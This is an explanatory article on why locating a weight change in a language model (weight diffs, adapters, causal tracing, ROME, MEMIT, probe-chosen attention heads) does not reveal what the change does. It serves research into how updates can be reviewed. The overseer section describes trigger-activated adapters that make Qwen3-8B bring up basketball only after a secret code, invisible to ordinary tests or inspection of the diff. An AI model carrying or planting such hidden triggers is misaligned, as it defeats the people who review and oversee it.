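# Why localizing a change in a neural network does not reveal what it does

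## What does it mean to locate a change in a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers choose the training procedure that sets these numbers, but nobody writes the individual values, and nobody can say what most of them are for. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

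Developers keep changing a model's weights, the numbers it computes with, after the first round of training. They may train the model further on a narrower set of examples (fine-tuning), reward some of its answers over others (reinforcement learning), or calculate new values for a few weights to alter a single fact (editing). Any such change is called an update. Anyone who has both versions of the model can see which weights changed and by how much, but may still not know what the model now does differently.

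### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing and only carries information between layers.

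Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of these models, write the work of one layer as two additions. Leaving out a rescaling step, and with h for the vector that enters the layer, they are:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the layers have added so far.

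"Attn" stands for attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. A head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, blends information from them in those proportions, and adds the blend to the current token's stream. "MLP" stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same token's stream, and an MLP block can then combine them into a representation of the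 Golden Gate Bridge.

In the classical design, each layer has six large weight matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP block, which together hold most of the model's parameters. Each component takes its input from a shared total that earlier components have added to, so its output can change even when its own weights have not, because an earlier component has added something new.

### Weight diffs and adapters

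The weight diff is the new parameters minus the old ones, Δθ = θ_new − θ_old. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* and say that weight diffs are not generally interpretable. The diff has one number for each parameter, or 175 billion for GPT-3, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter.

A common technique, low-rank adaptation (*LoRA*; Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), makes the list much shorter. It freezes the original weights and trains only a correction to them. The model originally computes W₀x, where W₀ is a weight matrix and x is its input. With the correction, it computes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The small number r sets the rank of the correction. A maps the input to r numbers, and B maps those to an output of length d,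 so the rank limits how many independent directions in the input the correction can respond to and how many it can add to the output. A rank-one update responds to one input direction and adds one output direction.

One attention matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 × 12,288 entries, about 151 million, while a rank-4 pair of A and B for the same matrix has 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the four attention matrices in each layer at rank 4, which cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They report that a rank of one or two can be enough. The full set of small matrices is called an adapter. An engineer can run it alongside the frozen base model or merge it by adding BA to W₀, and can undo the merge by subtracting BA.

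A short list of changes is easy to store but harder to interpret. *Memorization* (2025), a study of how models reproduce books, rebuilds 560 full-size update matrices from an adapter's A and B, using one exact multiplication per matrix. But the study cautions against judging a change's importance by its size, because a small change to a tiny weight may have a huge effect, while a large change to an already huge weight may have hardly any.

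### Two inferences that run in opposite directions

In most research on localization, a researcher picks something the model does, such as naming the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and then looks for the components responsible.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that carry instruction following in a fine-tuned model. They first found a direction in the residual stream associated with obeying an instruction, by averaging the difference between the model's internal states on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without one. Then they copied the fine-tuned weights of a single attention head or neuron into the base model and measured how far its internal state moved towards that direction. A score of 0 means that the copied weights restored nothing, and a score of 1 means that they closed the whole gap between the two models.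 They copied weights because a component can look crucial while the model runs merely because it gathers signals from earlier layers, even if its own parameters carry little of the ability. The best candidates for carrying the ability were in shallow layers, and heads in the middle layers collected and routed their output.

This careful work depends on the researchers' initial choice of a behaviour, instruction following, and on prompts that bring it out. They also had the complete weight diff, and they explicitly do not assume that instruction following is the only thing it changed. Their scores do not measure any other effects of the fine-tuning.

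Someone reviewing an update has the opposite problem. They can subtract the old parameters θ from the new ones to get the exact change Δθ, which shows where the model changed, but they don't know how its behaviour changed. If f_θ(x) is the output of a model with parameters θ on input x, the reviewer wants to know on which inputs f_{θ+Δθ}(x) differs from f_θ(x) in a way that matters, and what the difference is. Any one input is easy to check by running both models. But a behaviour is what a model outputs over a range of inputs, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

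Goel and colleagues define this as a formal task, which is to answer a question in ordinary language about how a model M differs from a fine-tuned version M′. They point out that the reverse task is much simpler, since anyone with the equipment can choose a difference and train a model to have it. They make test cases with known answers this way, but an overseer usually has the diff without the answer.

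Knowing the purpose of the training only partly helps to identify what changed. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) concerns changes that the trainers may not have intended, and identifies side effects outside the training objective as the case that matters in practice. *Diff Mining* (2026) starts from the related difficulty that a change in behaviour may be subtle and appear only in rare contexts that nobody thought to try. Neither description of the problem includes an estimate of how often it arises.

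### Four meanings of "localized"

Some of the confusion arises because researchers use the same word for different claims. A survey posted as a preprint in August 2026, without peer review, distinguishes three such claims. The distinction is worth adopting however the preprint is received, because each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

Representational localization means that some piece of information can be recovered from a limited set of internal units. For example, if a simple classifier trained on the internal states of one layer can predict the length of the input sentence, then sentence length is localized in that layer in this sense. The same information may also be recoverable from other layers, and the model may not use it in any of them.

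Causal localization means that intervening on a limited set of units changes the behaviour. The standard method for locating facts is causal tracing, which corrupts the input, restores the original internal states one place at a time and measures how far each restoration recovers the right answer. The result can depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16 when the prompt placed the tower "in the middle of" a city, at layer 12 when it began "You can find the Eiffel Tower", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. A few prompts cannot show how common such shifts are, but they do show that a claim about which layer holds a fact must specify the wording used.

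Editable localization means that changing a limited region of the parameters can alter one piece of knowledge without altering the rest. For example, an engineer might edit one MLP matrix so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still places the Colosseum in Rome and Big Ben in London. The location where tracing finds a fact is not necessarily the best place to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues could change facts by editing weights elsewhere.

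The three can coincide, but their definitions don't require it, and evidence for one does not establish another. Barez and colleagues call localization a useful starting point, but warn that even a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism, because transformers tend to store and process the same information in several places.

Updates call for a fourth sense, the site of a recorded change, which is the set of parameters where the weight diff is not zero. The other senses involve hypotheses about how the model works. For example, a better experiment could overturn the claim that a fact is localized in layer 16. The site of a recorded change is found only by comparing weights, so it is certain given accurate copies of both models, but it carries no information about function.

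With adapters, the location of a change may reveal even less, because the engineer chooses it before training begins. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights and froze the MLP blocks, for simplicity and efficiency. Every change they recorded therefore lies in attention, but this doesn't show that the new abilities are specific to attention, because training could not change anything else. Goel and colleagues attached adapters to every linear module except the embedding layers, so the change they made is located nearly everywhere in the model.

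### What an overseer needs to know

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions about their orders. A contractor delivers an adapter of about 35 megabytes that is meant to make the answers shorter. The adapter leaves the base model unchanged, and the company can remove it at any time. An overseer at the company has to judge whether the adapter is safe to keep.

The overseer can list every matrix that the adapter alters and every number in it, but cannot answer from that list the questions that the decision depends on. They may well not have the examples on which the contractor trained the adapter. Goel and colleagues note that fine-tuning datasets are often unpublished or too large to work with directly.

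One question is which outputs have changed. If the change was meant to make a model's answers shorter, a few trials will show whether it did. The overseer also has to find out whether the model now leaves out the returns deadline or promises refunds that it used to refuse, and can't tell from the request for shorter answers where to look.

Knowing where a change is also doesn't reveal which inputs make it appear. Goel and colleagues trained thousands of rank-one adapters, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic when the input contained a trigger. With one of them attached, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, brings up American professional basketball if the user's message opens with "Your SEP code is 432". Asked with that code whether language models are smart, it compared them to the star players on an NBA team. With a different code, or none, it answered like any other assistant.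 Some of the adapters were also unreliable, so a single question with the correct code did not always bring the topic out. An overseer who had the complete diff and tried a few hundred ordinary questions would very likely notice nothing. Although the diff has the lowest possible rank, it contains no legible mention of basketball or of a code.

More testing reduces the uncertainty but cannot remove it. As Barez and colleagues observe, a behavioural test can confirm that a capability is present, but not that it is absent. However many harmless transcripts the company's overseer collects, they show only how the model responded to the prompts in them.

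The record of changed weights helps the company undo the change. While the adapter is separate, the company can detach it and recover the old model exactly. If an engineer has merged it, subtracting BA restores the old weights, as long as someone has kept A and B. If the company has since trained the merged model further, subtracting BA no longer restores the old weights. The later training started from weights that included the adapter, so the subtraction leaves a combination of weights that nobody has run.

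## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell you where to edit it?

Knowing where a language model stores a fact appears to tell you little about where to edit it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced facts to one region of the network and changed them by editing that region. But when Hase and colleagues (2023) compared the tracing and editing results one fact at a time, they found almost no relationship between them.

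### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example the Space Needle, its location, and Seattle. A model that has learned this fact completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers ran the model three times to find out which of its internal vectors mattered for that answer.

The clean run is an ordinary one, in which they save every vector. For the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model still receives "is in downtown" but has lost much of the information about what is there, so it gives "Seattle" a lower probability. The restoration run uses the same kind of noisy input, except that at one token and one layer the researchers put back the vector they saved from the clean run. The model then finishes its computation from one clean vector and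 many damaged ones. With o for the correct object, the effect of restoring that vector is:

indirect effect = P(o | noisy subject, one vector restored) − P(o | noisy subject)

In an example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one vector raised it to 0.30, the indirect effect would be 0.299, about a third of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer produces a map of where it raises the probability.

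Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also helped, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there.

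They also restored the outputs of the MLP blocks and of attention separately. At the last subject token, the MLP blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. They then restored a vector while holding the MLP blocks at their corrupted outputs. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that the clean information there had acted through the MLP blocks above. Freezing attention in the same way made no comparable difference.

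They proposed a mechanism based on these results. At the last token of the subject's name, MLP blocks in the middle layers identify the subject and add stored information about it to the residual stream. Attention in the higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

### ROME

Causal tracing only shows where information passes through the vectors the model computes for each prompt. To test whether the weights of the middle MLP blocks hold the facts, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They reasoned that if one of these blocks stores facts, rewriting a single entry in it should change a single fact.

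ROME changes only W, the second matrix of one MLP block. It treats W as a lookup table that turns a key k into a value v, so that Wk = v. The key is the pattern of neuron activity at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is what the block adds to the residual stream.

An edit takes three steps. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris, the engineer first finds the key for "Space Needle", k\*, by averaging the neuron activity over 50 short random texts that end with the name. The next step is to find a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it. An optimizer searches for this value, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The last step writes the pair into the matrix with a formula:

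Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The correction is a rank-one update to the matrix W. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator cancels and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*). The output for any other key k also changes, in proportion to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarizes which keys are common. Its inverse gives less weight to directions that many keys share, which keeps the disturbance to other stored facts as small as the formula allows.

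ROME did well against the alternatives of its time. The researchers tested it on CounterFact, a dataset they built of 21,919 false statements for a model to learn, with rewordings and similar subjects that an edit should not affect. On 7,500 of these statements in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer matched ROME on the original statements, but the true answer was more likely for only 40.4% of similar subjects. After ROME taught the model that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, the same error it made before the edit.

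Meng and colleagues applied ROME at many different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and carried over to new wordings best around layer 18, close to where the effects in tracing had been strongest. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

However, their own theory left a gap in this argument. They conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit might succeed in a layer that had never stored the fact.

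### Comparing tracing and editing one fact at a time

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that the model already completed correctly, so that there was a stored fact to locate. They traced many of these facts to layers outside 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit in this model. Some were traced to layers 1 to 3 and others to 16 to 20.

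For each fact they used ROME to insert a false answer at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. They measured success with the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5 because it closes half the gap between 0.02 and 1. For each layer, they also calculated the tracing effect as the fraction of the probability lost to noise that was recovered by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at once. They used the token where restoration recovered the most.

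Edits at layer 6 tended to work slightly worse on the facts that tracing places there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. If a fact were easiest to change where the model stores it, the correlation should be positive.

They then tried to predict the rewrite score for every combination of fact and layer, and measured the accuracy of each method with R², the share of the variation in the scores that its predictions account for. An R² of 0 means that the method does no better than always guessing the overall average, and an R² of 1 means that it gets every score right. Predicting each score from the layer alone, using that layer's average, gave an R² of 0.947. Fitting a straight line through the tracing effects gave 0.016. Fitting a separate line for each layer, which uses both the layer and the tracing effect, gave 0.948. Once the layer was known,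 the tracing result added almost nothing to the prediction of an edit's success.

The result was the same on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, and when the researchers located facts by setting internal vectors to zero instead of restoring them. It was also the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing should have been most useful for these facts, because their concentrated effects rule out the possibility that every layer holds a little of the fact. Layer alone gave an R² of 0.927 for them, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.929.

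### Five versions of the editing problem

Inserting a false answer may be the wrong task to compare with tracing. Tracing measures how a model recovers a true answer from a damaged input, while ROME makes the model give a false answer to an intact input. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four more editing problems. Their example is the Autonomous University of Madrid, which the model correctly places in Spain.

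Error Injection, the original task, makes the model give a wrong answer such as "Sweden". Tracing Reversal makes the model give whatever answer it gave when noise hid the subject. Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain", and Fact Amplification raises it further. Fact Forcing makes the model answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject. It has little practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing.

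They tried four methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. Both kinds of fine-tuning limited how far any weight could move. The table gives R² for two of these methods, first with the layer as the only predictor and then with tracing added.

| Editing problem | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 0.947 → 0.948 | 0.775 → 0.777 |
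| Tracing Reversal | 0.294 → 0.310 | 0.751 → 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.857 → 0.858 | 0.698 → 0.700 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.880 → 0.880 | 0.424 → 0.436 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.422 → 0.425 | 0.634 → 0.666 |

The largest gain in explained variance, 3.2 percentage points, came from Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, and at many layers the facts with larger tracing effects were easier to edit. But the layer alone had left about 37% of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounted for less than a tenth of that. An engineer would still have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

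Erasure is the case that matters most for safety, since a developer may want to remove dangerous knowledge instead of replacing it. In this case, tracing added 0.3 points or less with all four methods.

### Was there anything left for tracing to predict?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. When almost every edit succeeds, there is little variation for any measurement to predict, so we would expect a correlation near zero even if tracing were informative.

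Layer alone probably predicted success so well, with a figure of 0.947, mainly because edits at layer 28 failed and nearly all the others worked. The errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If every edit at layer 28 had scored 0 and every edit at the other eight layers had scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.31.

The paper's appendix reports measures with more room to vary. The paraphrase score applies the rewrite formula to reworded prompts. For ROME, the choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.279 on this score. That left more than 70% of the variation unexplained, but adding tracing raised R² only to 0.303. The neighbourhood score measures whether predictions about similar subjects stayed the same. Layer alone gave an R² of 0.011, and layer and tracing together gave 0.015. This result is harder to interpret, because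 R² is a proportion and doesn't show how much the neighbourhood scores varied.

The average of all three scores is more useful because it varied in ways the layer didn't explain. Predicting it from the layer alone left a typical error of 0.133, far more than the rewrite score could have contributed. Adding the tracing effect raised R² only from 0.620 to 0.629, and at most layers, larger tracing effects were weakly associated with worse edits.

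The other editing methods also partly avoid the problem. When MEMIT inserted false answers, the choice of layer left about a third of the variation in the rewrite score unexplained, and adding the tracing results reduced that share by 0.1 percentage points.

The negative result therefore still holds, although the headline figures make the experiment look like a stronger test than it was. The high scores also show that an edit need not be made where tracing finds the fact, since ROME scored above 96% on the same 652 facts at layers as far apart as 1 and 25.

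Hase and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their experiments. They used short English prompts about simple relations, and no model larger than GPT-J, which is small by current standards.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

To explain their result, Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since the model builds up its information about the Space Needle gradually, a strong enough addition at one layer could outweigh what five or ten others contribute, whether they come before or after it.

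This is close to the earlier conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact, but Hase and colleagues see a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones, so where a fact enters the stream should matter. Both teams cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues of what happens when a transformer's layers are reordered. Meng and colleagues cite it as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage. The two readings may be compatible if neighbouring layers are roughly interchangeable and distant ones are not, but that would not explain why edits work over such a wide range of layers. Hase and colleagues left the hypothesis for others to test.

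If that is right, an overseer could not conclude from a weight diff that an update had left a fact alone, even if tracing placed the fact in layer 5 of the old model and the diff showed a change only in layer 20.

They still consider causal tracing useful because it correctly shows where the model's vectors carry factual information, and because it helped reveal the importance of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average. But an editor needs to know where an edit will work best, which causal tracing does not measure.

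### Agreement on average

Researchers still find that tracing and editing point to the same part of a network. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found this in masked diffusion models, a newer kind of language model. These models start with an answer made of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, whereas ordinary language models write from left to right. Park and Jo compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of similar size, LLaMA and Qwen. In all four, tracing pointed to the MLP blocks in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token.

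For the edits they used MEMIT, which Meng and others published later in 2022 to change many facts at once. MEMIT extends ROME's formula to a batch. If the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the gaps between the outputs they need and the outputs they currently get, the change to the matrix is:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT also spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. It first calculates a target for what the residual stream should contain after the last of these layers. It then edits the layers in order, dividing the remaining gap to the target equally among the layers not yet edited. With four layers, the first edit closes a quarter of the gap, the second a third of what is left, the third half, and the fourth all of it. MEMIT recalculates the keys and the gap after each edit because changing one layer alters what the later ones receive.

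Park and Jo edited 500 facts together in four consecutive layers, and repeated this at different depths in the network. Edits succeeded over a broad range of layers and worked best in the early-to-middle ones. This range overlapped with the one tracing had found but did not match it exactly, so they chose the layers for their later experiments by measuring how well edits worked.

This does not contradict the results for GPT-J, because it concerns averages. Suppose that tracing places half of a set of facts at layer 4 and half at layer 8, and that edits work best at layer 6 for all of them. The average traced layer is then the best one to edit, even though no individual fact is traced to it. Park and Jo could not test for agreement on individual facts, since they traced one set of facts and edited another. They say that they compared patterns across layers, not single facts. The experiment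 in which ROME edits and tracing both peaked in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL also compared averages.

Even when the average location is right, it may not be enough for an edit to succeed. The best region for editing was the same in LLaDA and LLaMA, and edits to one-token answers succeeded 92% and 98% of the time, respectively. With four-token answers, LLaDA's rate fell to 27% and LLaMA's to 89%. LLaDA's rate fell so far because the edit had to keep working while the model filled in the answer, and the researchers had optimized it only for a completely blank answer. When they also optimized it for partly filled answers, LLaDA's success rate rose to 73%, with the same layers and formula.

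### Finding the mechanism instead of the output

The best evidence that location does help comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that causal tracing measures a component's effect on the final answer, so it tends to favour the parts of the network that fetch a fact and put it into words. Editing those parts may stop the model from giving the old answer in one format while leaving the knowledge available in other formats. They wanted instead to edit the earlier stage, where the model looks the fact up.

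They found this stage by hand. One dataset covers 1,567 athletes, each of whom plays basketball, baseball or American football. They trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors at each layer, and looked for the layers where accuracy rose quickly. In Llama-3-8B these were layers 2 to 8. CounterFact's answers are too varied for such classifiers, so for that dataset they first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLP blocks that supply those components with information.

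Next they fine-tuned only the lookup blocks, training the model to give the new answers for the chosen facts, keep its answers for the others, and still predict ordinary text. For comparison, they trained the same number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing), or at random. They also tried training all the MLP blocks, and training the whole model.

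All the methods edited about equally well when tested on prompts in the training format. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice prompts after assigning the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, only the edits to the lookup blocks carried over to any meaningful extent. Their accuracy on the new answers was more than 40% higher than that of the other methods.

The results were less one-sided when the task was to make a model forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport, so lower is better.

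| Parts trained | Original format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |

Training the lookup blocks worked best, but training the whole model came fairly close. Causal tracing did far worse than not localizing at all. Guo and colleagues say their results confirm the doubts about causal tracing, but also show that the relationship between localization and editing is "more nuanced" than Hase's team had argued.

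They also tested whether the old knowledge would come back. After an edit, they retrained the model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. When they had used causal tracing to choose which components to edit, the model recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% when they had edited the lookup blocks. Editing the whole model, all the MLP blocks or random components again gave results competitive with editing the lookup blocks. On CounterFact, the test did not distinguish the methods, since no edited model recovered more than 7%.

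The researchers' explanation has some direct support. After edits to the components chosen by tracing, classifiers could still detect the athlete's original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. After edits to the lookup blocks, the classifiers detected the new sport more often and earlier.

This is good evidence that knowing how a model retrieves facts can make edits more robust. But it concerns a different kind of location from the one tested on GPT-J. Guo and colleagues chose one set of blocks for a whole group of facts and did not try to predict which layer would suit which fact. In the CounterFact experiment, these blocks contained over a billion parameters. The choice of location again made little difference to whether the edited model gave the new answer when asked in the usual way.

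### Learning other things than facts

An update may also teach a model a new word, a rule of conduct or a procedure. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared five kinds of learning by training adapters in an early, middle or late quarter of a model's layers, or in all of them. They then measured whether the model had learned the material, could apply it to new cases, and applied it only where it belonged.

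The best place for an adapter depended on what the model had to learn and which measure was used. In Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter in the early layers taught the meaning of a new word almost as well as a full adapter (97.2% against 99.7%), and the model misapplied the word less often. But it was more than 44 percentage points worse at using the word in new cases. For rules about when to take an action, a late adapter was best at teaching the action, while a middle one was better at teaching when to hold back. The middle layers were the best single region for applying cause-and-effect rules and procedures to new cases.

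When adapters were limited to part of the network, the model learned new facts best with them in late layers, where it learned 52.1%, compared with 32.4% in early layers. With an adapter in every layer, it learned 89.6%. Late adapters also worked better than early ones for applying facts to new cases in all five models tested. This seems to reverse the result for athletes, where the most robust edits were to blocks near the start of the network, but the tasks differ in several ways. Guo and colleagues overwrote facts that the model already knew by changing its MLP weights directly, while Ramnauth and Scassellati taught invented facts through low-rank adapters. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which explains the different results.

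Ramnauth and Scassellati's results show that a rule drawn from work on facts, such as "edit the early-to-middle MLP blocks", need not hold for other kinds of learning. The rule may not carry over between models either. When they compared the full pattern of results across the five models, the kind of learning accounted for 25.0% of the variation and the choice of model for 34.2%. They did not trace where the models stored anything, so their results cannot show whether tracing would have predicted the best place to train.

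## Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is stored?

Researchers change one component, see the model behave as they expected, and conclude that the behaviour is stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference on truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They found that editing randomly chosen components often worked as well as editing the ones that seemed to hold the trait.

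Researchers still infer where a behaviour is stored from where an edit succeeds. *Steer2Edit* (2026) edited individual attention heads and neurons to change several traits. The best edits for truthfulness were mainly to a few attention heads, while those for efficient reasoning were to neurons in many layers. The researchers took this as confirmation that the model encodes different traits in different kinds of component.

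### Steering with a few attention heads

The test case came from an earlier paper, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which had looked for attention heads connected with truthfulness and used them to make models answer more truthfully. Its questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. One example is what scholars once thought about the shape of the Earth.

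For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer the model has just read is true. In the model LLaMA-7B, many probes did no better than guessing, which gives 50%, but the best reached 83.3%. The researchers took the heads with the most accurate probes and added a fixed vector to the output of each one while the model wrote its answers:

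new output = old output + ασθ

Here θ is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, σ is how much the outputs normally vary along that direction, and α is the strength of the shift. Because the added vector never changes, an engineer can also make the same shift by updating the model's weights, altering one set of constants in each layer.

Li and colleagues multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model could not score well by always replying "I have no comment". The shift raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. In LLaMA-7B itself, the score was 30.5% with no shift, 42.3% with a shift at selected heads, and 35.4% with a shift at every head. Li and colleagues concluded that a subset of heads seemed to play an "outsized role" in processing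 truthfulness.

### A comparison that favoured the chosen heads

Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment on Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. They used 60% of the questions for training and chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As a control, they drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, calculated a shift for each head in the same way, and tried a range of strengths for each set.

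The chosen heads gave much better scores than the random ones, with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, so chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large. Shifting the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

However, the same measurements were used both to choose the heads and to decide how to shift them. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate, and the direction between its average outputs for the two will be mostly noise. The control may therefore have compared good edits at the chosen heads with poor edits at the others.

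The same problem can affect newer work. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which presents a method for changing a model's default language, applies the same editing rule to the selected neurons and, as a control, to random ones. If the rule suits the selected neurons better, the random ones will do worse even if a different edit to them would have worked.

### Finding the best edit for each location

A fairer comparison uses the best edit available at each location. To find it, Wang and Veitch turned the training questions into 6,560 pairs of one true and one false answer. They then used IPO, a method for training a model to favour some answers over others. For a question x with a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, training moves the following quantity towards a fixed target:

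log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

An answer has probability π under the edited model and π₀ under the original. The quantity is positive when the edit has made the true answer more likely relative to the false one. The target prevents training from pushing the two answers apart without limit.

The edit is a rank-one update to W, the matrix that carries the outputs of a layer's heads into the residual stream:

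new stream = original stream + (a · o)Wb

The list o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Training sets a, which determines how strongly the edit acts on each input, and b, which determines what the edit adds to the stream. Since b has a separate section for each head, the researchers could confine an edit to certain heads by fixing the other sections at zero.

They first trained the edit with every head available, to see how good the result could be. They describe this benchmark as tuning the entire model, although it changes only the matrix W in each layer. This edit did far better than the simple shifts, so shifting every head in LLaMA-7B probably worked poorly more because of the editing method than because of the number of heads.

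The optimized edit did about as well as the benchmark when it was confined to the 16 chosen heads, but optimized edits at the random heads, where the simple shifts had done so little, were often just as good. Without that comparison, the result at the chosen heads would have been about the strongest evidence for location that an edit could provide.

Since editing 16 heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, Wang and Veitch also drew 24 single heads at random and optimized an edit for each. Five matched the benchmark, and no probe on those five was accurate. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well, though 24 heads are too few for a precise estimate.

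The location still made some difference, since the other 19 heads did not match the benchmark. The edits were also less local than "a single head" suggests, because the method restricts b but not a. The strength of an edit that writes through one head can therefore depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer.

### What remains of the evidence for the chosen heads

On multiple-choice questions, the optimized edits still scored slightly better at the chosen heads than at random heads. These questions test which of several fixed answers the model assigns the highest probability. A model may assign a true answer a higher probability than a false one but write something else when it answers freely. The chosen heads may therefore have more to do with the probabilities the model assigns to statements than with what it writes, but Wang and Veitch caution that this is not rigorous evidence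 either.

Their experiment covers one trait in one fairly small model. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that shifts at heads chosen by probes also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. The models tested included the newer Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2. But the paper compared these shifts with an instruction to stay truthful and with shifts in random directions, so it does not show how well an optimized edit would have worked at other heads.

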